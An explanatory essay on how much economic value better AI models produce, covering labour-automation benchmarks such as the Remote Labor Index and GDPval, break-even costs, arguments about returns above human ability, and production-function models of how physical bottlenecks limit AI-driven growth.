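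*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents' work with freelancers' work on the same projects. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the paper's first results, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Scale AI attributes the early failures mostly to amateurish quality and incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too soon.

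Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

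The rise reflects changes in how the agents were run as well as better models. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and the testers had added a second agent that criticised the work until it improved or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop raised scores, but it has not yet carefully studied how results change with spending, so it is unknown how much of the increase a customer would have got from a better model at the old budget.

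The budgets are large enough to affect whether AI is worth using. Suppose each model succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. Fable 5, with a 15.8 percent success rate, would then save an average of $100 in freelancers' fees per project, but an attempt could cost up to $150. Opus 4.8, with an 8.3 percent success rate, would save $53, leaving $3 for checking if an attempt used its full $50 budget. Fable 5.2, with a 41.3 percent success rate, would save $261. If its attempts also cost $150, it would pay for itself as long as checking cost less than $111. On these assumptions, moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would save another $47 per project but cost another $100, while moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 would save another $161 at no extra cost. Actual spending was often below the limit, so the success rates needed to break even are lower than these figures imply.

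Checking these projects properly takes skill. One project asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the checking of AI work with an agent that opened the files and judged them as a client would. The agent accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent, so the humans rejected at least 65 percent of the projects it accepted. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help a client choose a model, but it accepts too much bad work to decide whether a result is usable.

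### Why the same model can score 39 percent and 2 percent

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare an AI's work with a professional's. GPT-5 had a success rate of 39 percent on GDPval tasks and 1.67 percent on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so it was worth trying on the average GDPval task but not on the average freelance project.

The kind of work probably explains more of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index than project length does. GDPval contains many written documents and spreadsheets, while the index's freelance projects include a lot of animation, architecture and 3D design. Agents did best on the index at sound effects, logos, report writing and looking up data. A project may also have many files that must match, and early agents sometimes drew a house differently in each view. The freelance projects do take longer, 29 hours on average compared with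 about 7 for GDPval tasks, but length can't be the main reason for the gap because success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer.

A third test covers more occupations but measures something else. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) started with about 4.5 million real conversations between people and chatbots and matched them to the 2,087 work activities in a US government database. They found at least 50 suitable requests for only 143 activities, about 7 percent, and had a language model write requests for the rest. Their test questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, while they estimate that GDPval's cost more than $500,000.

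Wan and colleagues ran ten models and had another model judge whether each answer was better or worse than one from OpenAI's o3-mini. The scores measure only how a model compares with o3-mini, so they can't go into the break-even formula. A model might beat o3-mini nine times out of ten and still produce work that no employer would accept. The test still helps in choosing between models, since its scores by occupation had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's.

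It also found that the ten models differed most on activities that involve instructing or advising people, and least on checking and record-keeping, such as maintaining medical records. So a clinic might gain little from using a better model to maintain its records, but more from using one to explain procedures to staff. None of the ten was a 2026 frontier model, so the pattern may have changed.

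### How long a task to hand over

For software tasks, a company can use METR's time horizons to convert its break-even success rate into a task length. METR usually quotes the 50% horizon. A company that breaks even at a 32% success rate can hand over tasks longer than the 50% horizon, while one that needs 88% has to stick to much shorter tasks.

METR's original paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model completes half of all 10-hour tasks and 80 percent of 2-hour tasks, a logistic curve of the kind METR fits puts its success rate at 32 percent for tasks of about 24 hours. The longest task worth giving the model then depends on how expensive its errors are. The table uses the earlier thresholds and assumes that checking and mistakes become more expensive in proportion to task length.

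| Errors that get past the check | Break-even success rate | Longest task worth handing over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 24 hours |
| A tenth, each costing 10 times as much as the task | 64% | 5 hours |
| A tenth, each costing 50 times as much as the task | 88% | Just under 1 hour |

Every row uses the same model. Even if a developer lengthened its 50% horizon from 10 to 20 hours, the company in the last row would still have to keep its tasks below two hours.

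METR's recent figures are too uncertain for this kind of planning. In January 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on a revised set of tasks. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the January figure isn't directly comparable with later ones. After the correction, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough to show where such models start to fail.

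The method may not work for other jobs. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, as we would expect from the time horizon. But on the Remote Labor Index, success stayed flat or rose slightly with task length. The Center for AI Safety points out that models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. An employer with such a mix of work needs to know the success rate for each kind of task.

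### Unclear instructions, colleagues and responsibility

In these tests, somebody has already worked out what needs doing. To see how much that helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the missing context.

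In an office, somebody would have to supply those details. If explaining the market report to a model takes $25 more of the manager's time than sending the analyst a one-line request, the model's break-even success rate rises from 32 to 57 percent. A better model can help by succeeding more often or by needing less explanation, but a test that gives every model a complete brief measures only the success rate.

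In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversations with colleagues or on unwritten knowledge, such as what METR's programmers knew about their own projects.

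Epoch AI tested six models on work from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A model can fall short of that one organisation's standard and still be worth using. In the market-report example, a model that fails on half of the reports still saves $18 per report.

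Some information is written down, but the model can't access it. Wan and colleagues used a language model to simulate workers in different occupations and estimate, step by step, how much time a chatbot would save them. Apart from the limits of chatbots, such as being unable to handle physical objects, the main obstacles were privacy rules and company systems that the chatbot couldn't use. Because the workers were simulated, this is a plausible list of obstacles, not a measurement of lost time.

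The tests also don't measure the financial value of having someone else responsible for mistakes. A freelance accountant who makes a mistake may correct it for free, lose the client or have to pay compensation. If the client uses a model instead, the client usually bears the loss. An accountant's $100 fee therefore includes some protection that a $2 AI attempt doesn't, so the same uncaught error can cost the client more if the model makes it. The difference may be close to nothing for a logo, but for a tax return it could be enough to make the accountant cheaper overall, even if the model makes no more mistakes.

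## Do returns fall off above the level of human experts?

A company that gives a professional's work to an AI usually needs the work to be only as good as before, so its savings don't measure the value of ability beyond the expert level. GDPval also gave a model the same credit for slightly beating an expert as for beating one by a wide margin. Some researchers expect further ability to bring very little, while others think people are far from the limit of useful ability. Both sides have argued mostly from brains, chess programs and successful careers, but AI has now passed experts in a few fields, where we can look at what the extra ability produced.

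### Is there a best possible mind?

In March 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, argued that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound (quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog). He said people are wrong to picture it as something that can grow without limit, like height. He compared progress to making a ball rounder, where more smoothing barely changes a ball that is already nearly a perfect sphere. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He thinks of intelligence as the ability to extract information from data, and no mind can extract more than the data contain.

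Suppose the evidence available before 100 two-candidate elections would let a perfect reasoner predict 80 of the winners, and experts predict 76. Tossing a coin would get about 50, so experts already achieve 26 of the 30 extra correct predictions that reasoning makes possible. Even the most capable AI could add only four more. The other 20 elections are examples of what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call irreducible error, which comes from chance in the events themselves. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, and they think there are relatively few tasks, such as chess, where human limitations leave AI a lot of room to do better than people.

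Better data can raise the limit, but in a chaotic system the precision required rises steeply. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely extends the useful forecast by only 3.3 days, and adding another 3.3 days requires another tenfold increase in precision.

The argument is weaker the further people are from the bound, and nobody has measured that distance across many kinds of work. If the experts had predicted 60 winners instead of 76, a perfect reasoner would add 20. A small step towards the bound can also be worth a lot. Smith mentions the mirrors that Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high, and hardly any other company can make mirrors that smooth. Raising accuracy per step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent may also make long jobs with hidden errors possible.

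Chollet's claim also applies only to a narrow sense of intelligence. He grants that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he doesn't count these as intelligence, and he thinks people can get most of them from external tools. So returns on intelligence in his sense could be nearly exhausted while better AI systems kept producing more.

### Did evolution stop at the right place?

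The LessWrong writer who proposed the six capability intervals expected returns to fall steeply just past the human frontier, partly on evolutionary grounds. People dominate other species through intelligence, so natural selection should have kept raising it until more intelligence stopped helping. If so, the most intelligent people are already near the point where returns drop.

Others replied that brains stopped growing because of constraints that don't apply to machines. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. People also share the gains from their ideas with others. Suppose a slightly larger brain uses an extra 1,000 calories a week, and its owner builds better traps that bring a band of 20 people an extra 10,000. If the band shares equally, the owner gets 500 of those calories and is worse off. Natural selection would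 then work against the larger brain, even though the traps bring in ten times the extra calories it uses. Childbirth doesn't limit how many chips a developer can add, and a developer can charge the people who benefit.

This reply removes a reason to expect returns to fall sharply at the human level, but it doesn't suggest that returns beyond that level will be high. The point where evolution stopped shows only where the benefit to one animal's offspring no longer outweighed the drawbacks.

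Yudkowsky used the same history to argue that the returns to better brains did not fall off sharply during human evolution. Going from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and going from there to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. If each improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Brains also grew as their design improved. If early humans had gained nothing from thinking better, he argued, more efficient brains would have shrunk to save energy.

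His third argument is that improvements to the brain must have kept bringing sizeable benefits, because mutations with small benefits spread rarely and slowly. By the standard formulas, a mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 770 generations. With a 0.03 percent advantage, the chance is 0.06 percent and the time is about 77,000 generations, or 1.5 million years at 20 years per generation.

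Yudkowsky concedes several weaknesses. The three species are arbitrary markers, and competition may have come to depend more on brains, so that evolution put more pressure on intelligence in the second stretch. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that heads could have grown further and that the benefit may have levelled off recently. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may also come from language, which let people accumulate knowledge, and a species can gain that only once. (Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already crossed every such threshold.)

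Even if the argument is correct, it covers only the first half of the chain, from effort to capability. It shows that evolution didn't need exponentially more time to produce better brains, which counts against the idea that better minds always require exponentially more of everything. But its only measure of results is surviving offspring, and its evidence stops at the human level.

### Chess programs above the world champion

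Chess has a longer record above the human level, and an accepted scale. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Yudkowsky reports that an unchanged chess program seems to gain a fixed number of rating points each time its computing power is multiplied by the same factor. The table uses an assumed gain of 50 points per doubling.

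| Lead over the human champion | Computing power | Expected score against the champion | Expected score against the program one row up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 1 | 76% | |
| 400 points | 16 | 91% | 76% |
| 600 points | 256 | 97% | 76% |
| 800 points | 4,096 | 99% | 76% |

The last 200 points are almost worthless to someone who wants to beat the champion, but they are worth as much as the first 200 to someone who wants to beat other programs. Each doubling of compute adds as many rating points above the champion's level as below it. Go programs also passed quickly through the range between ordinary players and champions, although they probably had diminishing returns on compute as well.

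Better methods improved chess programs more than faster hardware did. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. By Yudkowsky's figures, the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached about 3,200 on a desktop computer that performed a fifth as many floating-point operations per second. The comparison overstates the newer program's efficiency, because the figure for Deep Blue leaves out its specialised chess chips.

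Chess therefore shows that ability can go well beyond the human level. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept chess as an exception. It has fixed rules and no hidden information, so a player who thinks better can nearly always use the advantage, while an election forecaster who thinks better often can't.

### Do the cleverest people achieve the most?

Comparing people seems to test directly whether more intelligence keeps bringing higher returns. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared Swedish men's scores on a compulsory military test with their later earnings. Ability and pay rose together up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed flat at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the sample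 was 59,387 men, and the researchers thought family resources or luck were more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

The study measures how clever high earners are, which is different from measuring how much clever people earn. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 men have high test scores, and that 300 of the high scorers and 900 of the others earn more than €60,000. High scorers then make up a quarter of this group. If pure luck lifts one in ten of the group above €120,000, those top earners will be 30 high scorers and 90 others, so high scorers still make up a quarter. Ability plateaus among top earners, yet 3 percent of high scorers earn more than €120,000, compared with 1 percent of everyone else.

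The plateau may also be specific to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used similar records from Finland and found no plateau. Men in the top 1 percent of earnings scored at the 80th percentile for ability on average, while those at the 90th percentile of earnings scored at about the 68th. Average earnings also rose with ability at every level, and rose faster near the top. Terviö called the draft very preliminary and couldn't explain why the two countries differed.

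Discoveries may be a better measure than pay. Terviö cites another Finnish study in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, in the United States, also found differences in later achievement within the top 1 percent of ability. These results suggest that returns don't level off within the human range, although high scorers may also differ in schooling and interests.

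We can't infer much about machines from this evidence, because human brains are all roughly the same size and design, and even a sharply bending curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Above the range the inventors cover, returns could soon flatten or keep rising. People also face limits that have nothing to do with ability. The most skilled surgeon in a country can operate on only a few patients a day, so the return on surgical skill looks small when we count patients.

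### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems can still be used to distinguish between models after ordinary tests have become too easy, and solving one produces a new result. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts work on the unit distance problem among the significant research contributions that AI has made on its own. Smith mentions a model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

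These successes show that the extra ability can produce discoveries, but not how often or at what cost. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved or made progress on ten open problems, and said the total cost was roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per problem, though the total may leave out failed attempts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the proofs came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, but that none had been peer reviewed.

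The figure is worse for a fixed list of problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) consists of 68 problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains the collection, chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean. Epoch AI (2026) allowed one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent. If it used its whole budget every time, the run cost $20,400, or $10,200 per solution.

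So the price per solution may be as low as $200 or as high as $10,200, depending largely on who chooses the problems. A developer that picks from hundreds of open problems can report the ones that are easy for its model. As those run out, the next solution should cost more than the previous average, unless a better model arrives. People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October 2026, so the set isn't hopelessly hard.

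The benchmark gives every model the same problems and budget, so it can measure the marginal return in discoveries. If the next model solves six problems instead of two, the improvement yields four more solutions per run. The benchmark doesn't measure the value of those solutions. One of Astra's ten results bears on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods, but solutions to most open problems in pure mathematics have no buyer. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem or whether the answer matters, so mathematicians still have to judge both. According to Smith, the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help understand the solution to the Jacobian conjecture. If the aim is for people to understand mathematics, the time they spend understanding a proof may soon cost more than producing it.

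### Smarter, faster or more numerous?

An AI can get more done than an expert by thinking better, working faster, or running many copies at once. When an AI beats the experts, the result alone doesn't show which of these was responsible, and Chollet's bound applies only to thinking better. A study of persuasion came close to separating the three.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 written conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a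 British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The researchers then looked for the source of the advantage and found that the AI supplied more information more quickly. When they limited it to human reply speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Much of the superhuman result therefore came from speed and volume, which fits Chollet's view better than the headline result does. The coaching also means the experts had room to improve. The experiments covered only written conversation, and an AI might do worse against a canvasser on a doorstep.

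Running many copies of an AI could add far more to donations than its threefold advantage in each conversation. Suppose a canvasser holds 50 conversations a day and raises £1 in each, for a total of £50. An AI that raised £3 in each of 50 conversations would bring in £150. If its copies held 5,000 conversations a day, they would bring in £15,000, though some of that money might otherwise have gone to other charities.

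Yudkowsky expected the opposite ranking for hard intellectual problems, in which adding minds helps least, making them larger or faster helps more, and improving their design helps most. His example was a 1999 game that Kasparov played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from young chess stars. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than any member could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example. People also can't copy a teammate's skill, whereas every copy of an AI model starts with all of the model's skill.

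How well extra copies of a model can make up for lower quality depends on whether someone can recognise a good answer. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts and Lean checks the proofs, 100 independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one solution. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs only ten attempts to reach 65 percent. The better model is then worth about ten times as much per attempt, and a customer can compare prices. Extra attempts help less if the copies all fail on the same problems, and they add nothing if the model has no chance of finding the answer. Without a reliable check, a customer with 100 different answers still has to guess which is right, as the chess team did when it voted.

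Some participants in the LessWrong debate concluded that the returns on superhuman intelligence hardly matter. They argued that if a computer could run a mind as good as John von Neumann's, people could make billions of copies, which would transform the world without being any cleverer than he was. Critics answered that each copy costs money to run and that a billion identical mathematicians would have to retrain before they could run a chemical factory. Retraining would take time, but once one copy had learned a skill such as accounting, the others could copy what it had learned. The running cost is a stronger objection, because in Ord's comparison an agent working on longer tasks could cost more per hour than a human engineer.

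Smith also expects large gains even if AI doesn't become much smarter than people. Zeiss's skill at making mirrors consists of countless small techniques that no single employee knows in full. An AI that received data from sensors and cameras throughout a factory might work out such techniques and suggest improvements much faster than people do. Smith thinks AI may also learn to use regularities in nature or society that are too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. Chollet believes that groups of people with ordinary computers can come close to what AI could do in science. Smith disagrees because people have to compress what they know into words before anyone else can use it. He gives no example of a factory that has improved this way, but AI's progress with language offers some support for his view. Researchers failed for decades to reduce language to simple rules,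 and AI models then learned to use it fluently.

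## What besides intelligence limits the result?

An AI that worked out how to make a smoother mirror would still need a factory, materials and time to make one. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed analysing such cases by their "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much additional intelligence would help. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, additional intelligence helps little without enough of its complementary inputs, the things that must increase along with it for it to stay useful.

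Amodei imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks their effect would vary by field and fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little.

### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei offers a list of limits, which he calls a guess:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
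- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead than people and computers already can.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight.
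- Physical laws set absolute limits. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

The time experiments take limits the gains from faster thinking more than the gains from better thinking. Suppose a project needs 12 rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes two months of laboratory work and two months of planning and analysis. The project lasts four years. An AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would cut that to two years, all of it laboratory work. If the AI also chose its experiments well enough to need only six rounds, the project would take one year.

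Amodei also expects these limits, apart from the laws of physics, to be tight at first and to loosen gradually as intelligence is used to work around many of them. For example, biologists might replace a test on animals with one on cells, physicists might build a larger accelerator sooner, and governments might simplify the rules for clinical trials.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing, arguably drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck. Some could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Amodei therefore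 guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could deliver 100 years' worth in one year, because experiments and new equipment need several rounds of trial and error.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers who make one major discovery also get more money and better laboratories, which helps them make the next. A discovery that could have come earlier shows that someone missed an opportunity, but not how many similar opportunities remain.

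### A thinking sector and a physical sector

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, turn the idea of complementary inputs into a production function, a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers work that requires a body or somebody's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, although both take a lot of thought. If I is the output of the intelligence sector and P the output of the physical sector, total output is

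Y = [w · P^ρ + (1 − w) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The weight w is how much the physical sector matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

Suppose the weights are equal and the physical input stays at 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula becomes

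Y = 2 / (1 + 1/I).

Raising intelligence (I) from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82, and raising it to 100 raises output only to 1.98. If the elasticity of substitution were 1, output would be the square root of P × I, and raising intelligence from 1 to 10 would raise output to 3.16.

| Intelligence | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.6 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
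| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 3.16 | 3.72 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 10 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.79 | 31.6 | 120 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, which is 2 in the first column. At I = 10, another tenfold increase in intelligence would raise output by 9 percent, while doubling the physical input would raise it by 83 percent, to 3.33. The elasticity of output with respect to intelligence falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.09 at I = 10 and 0.01 at I = 100. In a competitive market, this elasticity equals the intelligence sector's share of income, so AI could do an enormous amount of work and still earn a small part of total income.

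The ceiling on output depends on σ and on the physical sector's weight, w. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1/w times the starting level, so if the physical sector has a weight of 20 percent, output can still grow fivefold before it levels off. Kording and Marinescu's main simulations use that weight with σ = 0.6, which puts the ceiling at about 11 times the starting level.

Kording and Marinescu measure AI by effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), so their model covers the whole chain from inputs to output without a scale for capability. They conclude that output levels off however fast AI grows, as long as the physical input stays fixed and the two sectors are complements (σ below 1). If the sectors are substitutes (σ above 1), output can grow without limit. The model can't be used to determine which case is true, because σ is one of its inputs.

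### What happens to wages

AI has two opposite effects on wages in this model. If AI takes over accountants' work and they move to jobs in care homes, more care workers share the same buildings and equipment, which pushes their wages down. But AI also makes planning, paperwork and diagnosis cheap, which makes an hour of care more productive and pushes wages up.

In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, the amount of AI stays fixed while AI takes over a growing share of virtual work. Output rises throughout, but wages rise and then fall. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate this pattern, so the simulation shows only that wages could follow it. When they raised the physical sector's weight from 20 to 35 percent, wages rose throughout.

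When the amount of AI doubled every six months, wages rose while AI was taking over the virtual work and then levelled off, again without falling. With σ at 1.33 and AI doubling every two years, wages fell during the transition and then grew slowly, with no ceiling. Easier substitution is therefore better for output and for wages in the long run, but worse for wages while people are moving between sectors.

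In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in the physical sector rises, so a rising share would be a warning sign. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 study whose estimates imply that food preparation and similar jobs were losing share instead, so by their reasoning automation should still have been raising wages.

### Research as a set of tasks

A research laboratory has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats a research project as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, including AI. The rate of progress depends on

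[average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ),

where r is the amount of work done on each task. Three things then determine how much AI speeds up research: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, which θ measures. The lower θ is, the more the weakest task holds back the rest, as in O-ring production. Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

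About a third of research spending goes to things other than labour. If every machine that researchers now use became infinitely productive, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. AI can't replace microscopes, buildings or particle accelerators, so Jones also considers a case in which only half of the machine tasks improve. Research then becomes at most 44 percent faster.

If it lasts, a 44 percent speed-up would still raise annual productivity growth from 1.8 to about 2.6 percent. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times. Jones thinks the later gains would probably be smaller than the first ones, because further progress has become harder to achieve as economies and chips have advanced.

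A developer can improve AI at the tasks it already does or extend it to new ones. To see which helps more, take a project with ten equally important tasks. The laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it to get the fastest progress. With θ = −1, Jones's formula makes progress per dollar proportional to

1 / (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √c₁₀)²,

where each c is the cost of a unit of work on one task. Suppose a unit costs $1 when people do it, and AI already does five of the tasks. The table shows how much faster research becomes if AI gets ten times as productive at those five, or if it takes over a sixth task at its present productivity.

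| AI's work per dollar compared with people's | AI becomes ten times better at its five tasks | AI takes over a sixth task |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 131% faster | No change |
| 4 times as much | 68% faster | 15% faster |
| 100 times as much | 14% faster | 43% faster |

When AI is no cheaper than people, giving it another task saves nothing, so the developer should improve it first. When AI is 100 times as cost-effective, the five tasks people still do already take 91 percent of the budget, and giving AI one of them saves more than any improvement on the tasks it already does. The two options are equally good when AI does about 20 times as much work per dollar as people. In the middle row, AI would have to take over four more tasks to beat the tenfold improvement.

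Making AI more productive and having it take over more tasks has a much larger effect than doing either alone. Jones calculates that an infinitely productive AI could speed up research at most fourfold if it handled a quarter of the tasks people now do, tenfold if it handled about half, and 225-fold if it handled 90 percent.

This requirement matters for Amodei's prediction for biology. He imagines an AI that designs and directs experiments carried out by laboratory robots or people. If people still do most of the lab work, those tasks remain bottlenecks in Jones's model and a tenfold speed-up isn't possible. Amodei can still be right if robots take over that work, or if better ideas greatly reduce the number of experiments needed.

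### Software and drug development

Jones expects very capable AI to speed up software design enormously, because nearly all of that work is thinking, but to speed up drug development perhaps only modestly, because so much of that work is experiments. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, attributes the difference mainly to testing. An AI can write, run and correct a program thousands of times without any physical work, but somebody has to make a new drug and test it in cells, animals and patients.

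The same improvement in AI can have a much larger marginal return in one field than in another. Suppose AI can do nine of ten tasks in software and four of ten in drug development, and does 100 times as much work per dollar as people. Jones gives no figures for the two fields, so these shares are invented. Software research would then go 28 times as fast as it would with people doing everything, and drug research 2.4 times as fast. If AI became another 100 times as cost-effective, the new speed of software research would triple, but drug research would speed up by only 12 percent.

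Faster software research won't by itself speed up the economy as much. A company may have to wait for its staff to review new code, and customers also need food, housing and medical care. Jones calls this a double bottleneck because slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields hold back the economy.

### Can people and AI get around the bottlenecks?

Both models treat the difficulty of substitution as fixed, but firms usually find more ways to replace a scarce input given more time. A car maker with better simulation software might still crash 50 prototypes of its next car, because regulators and engineers trust the old tests. Ten years later it might crash five. If the elasticity of substitution rose from 0.5 to 1 over that time, a tenfold increase in intelligence would eventually give 3.16 times the output instead of 1.82.

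In Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Kording and Marinescu argue that substitution gets harder as it proceeds, because firms replace the easiest tasks first. They give the example of teaching, where AI may write perfect lesson plans but students still benefit from having a teacher in the room. American school districts that taught online during the COVID-19 pandemic had significantly worse results. Kording and Marinescu accept, though, that technology could make substitution easier by turning physical tasks into virtual ones.

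Robots could enlarge the physical sector. Smith points out in Noahpinion that AI runs on physical capital, so a country can reinvest part of its output in more data centres and robots, while it can't quickly increase its population. Better batteries also make robots easier to power, and an ant-sized robot can use the intelligence of a data centre. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, multiplying both intelligence and the physical input by ten multiplies output by ten, however easily one can substitute for the other.

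The growth rate of the physical sector therefore matters as much as its current size. Capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. If intelligence were abundant and the whole physical sector kept growing at that rate, output would double only about every 21 years. Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve more slowly than AI. They report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing considerably. Their source dates from 2021, so the last few years are a forecast. By contrast, they estimate that the price of AI halves about every six months.

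Past robot prices may be a poor guide to the future if robots are limited more by their control software than by their motors. Better AI would then make existing robots useful for more jobs, and robots could help build more robots. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes a similar loop in which AI and robots build more computer chips. According to the paper, the loop will probably level off eventually, possibly long before it reaches physical limits, because of diminishing returns or regulation.

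Kording and Marinescu answer that robots would move the boundary between the sectors without removing it. Whatever work machines still couldn't do cheaply would become the scarce input. In their model, wages would fall to zero if no such work remained. They consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation could make them more expensive.

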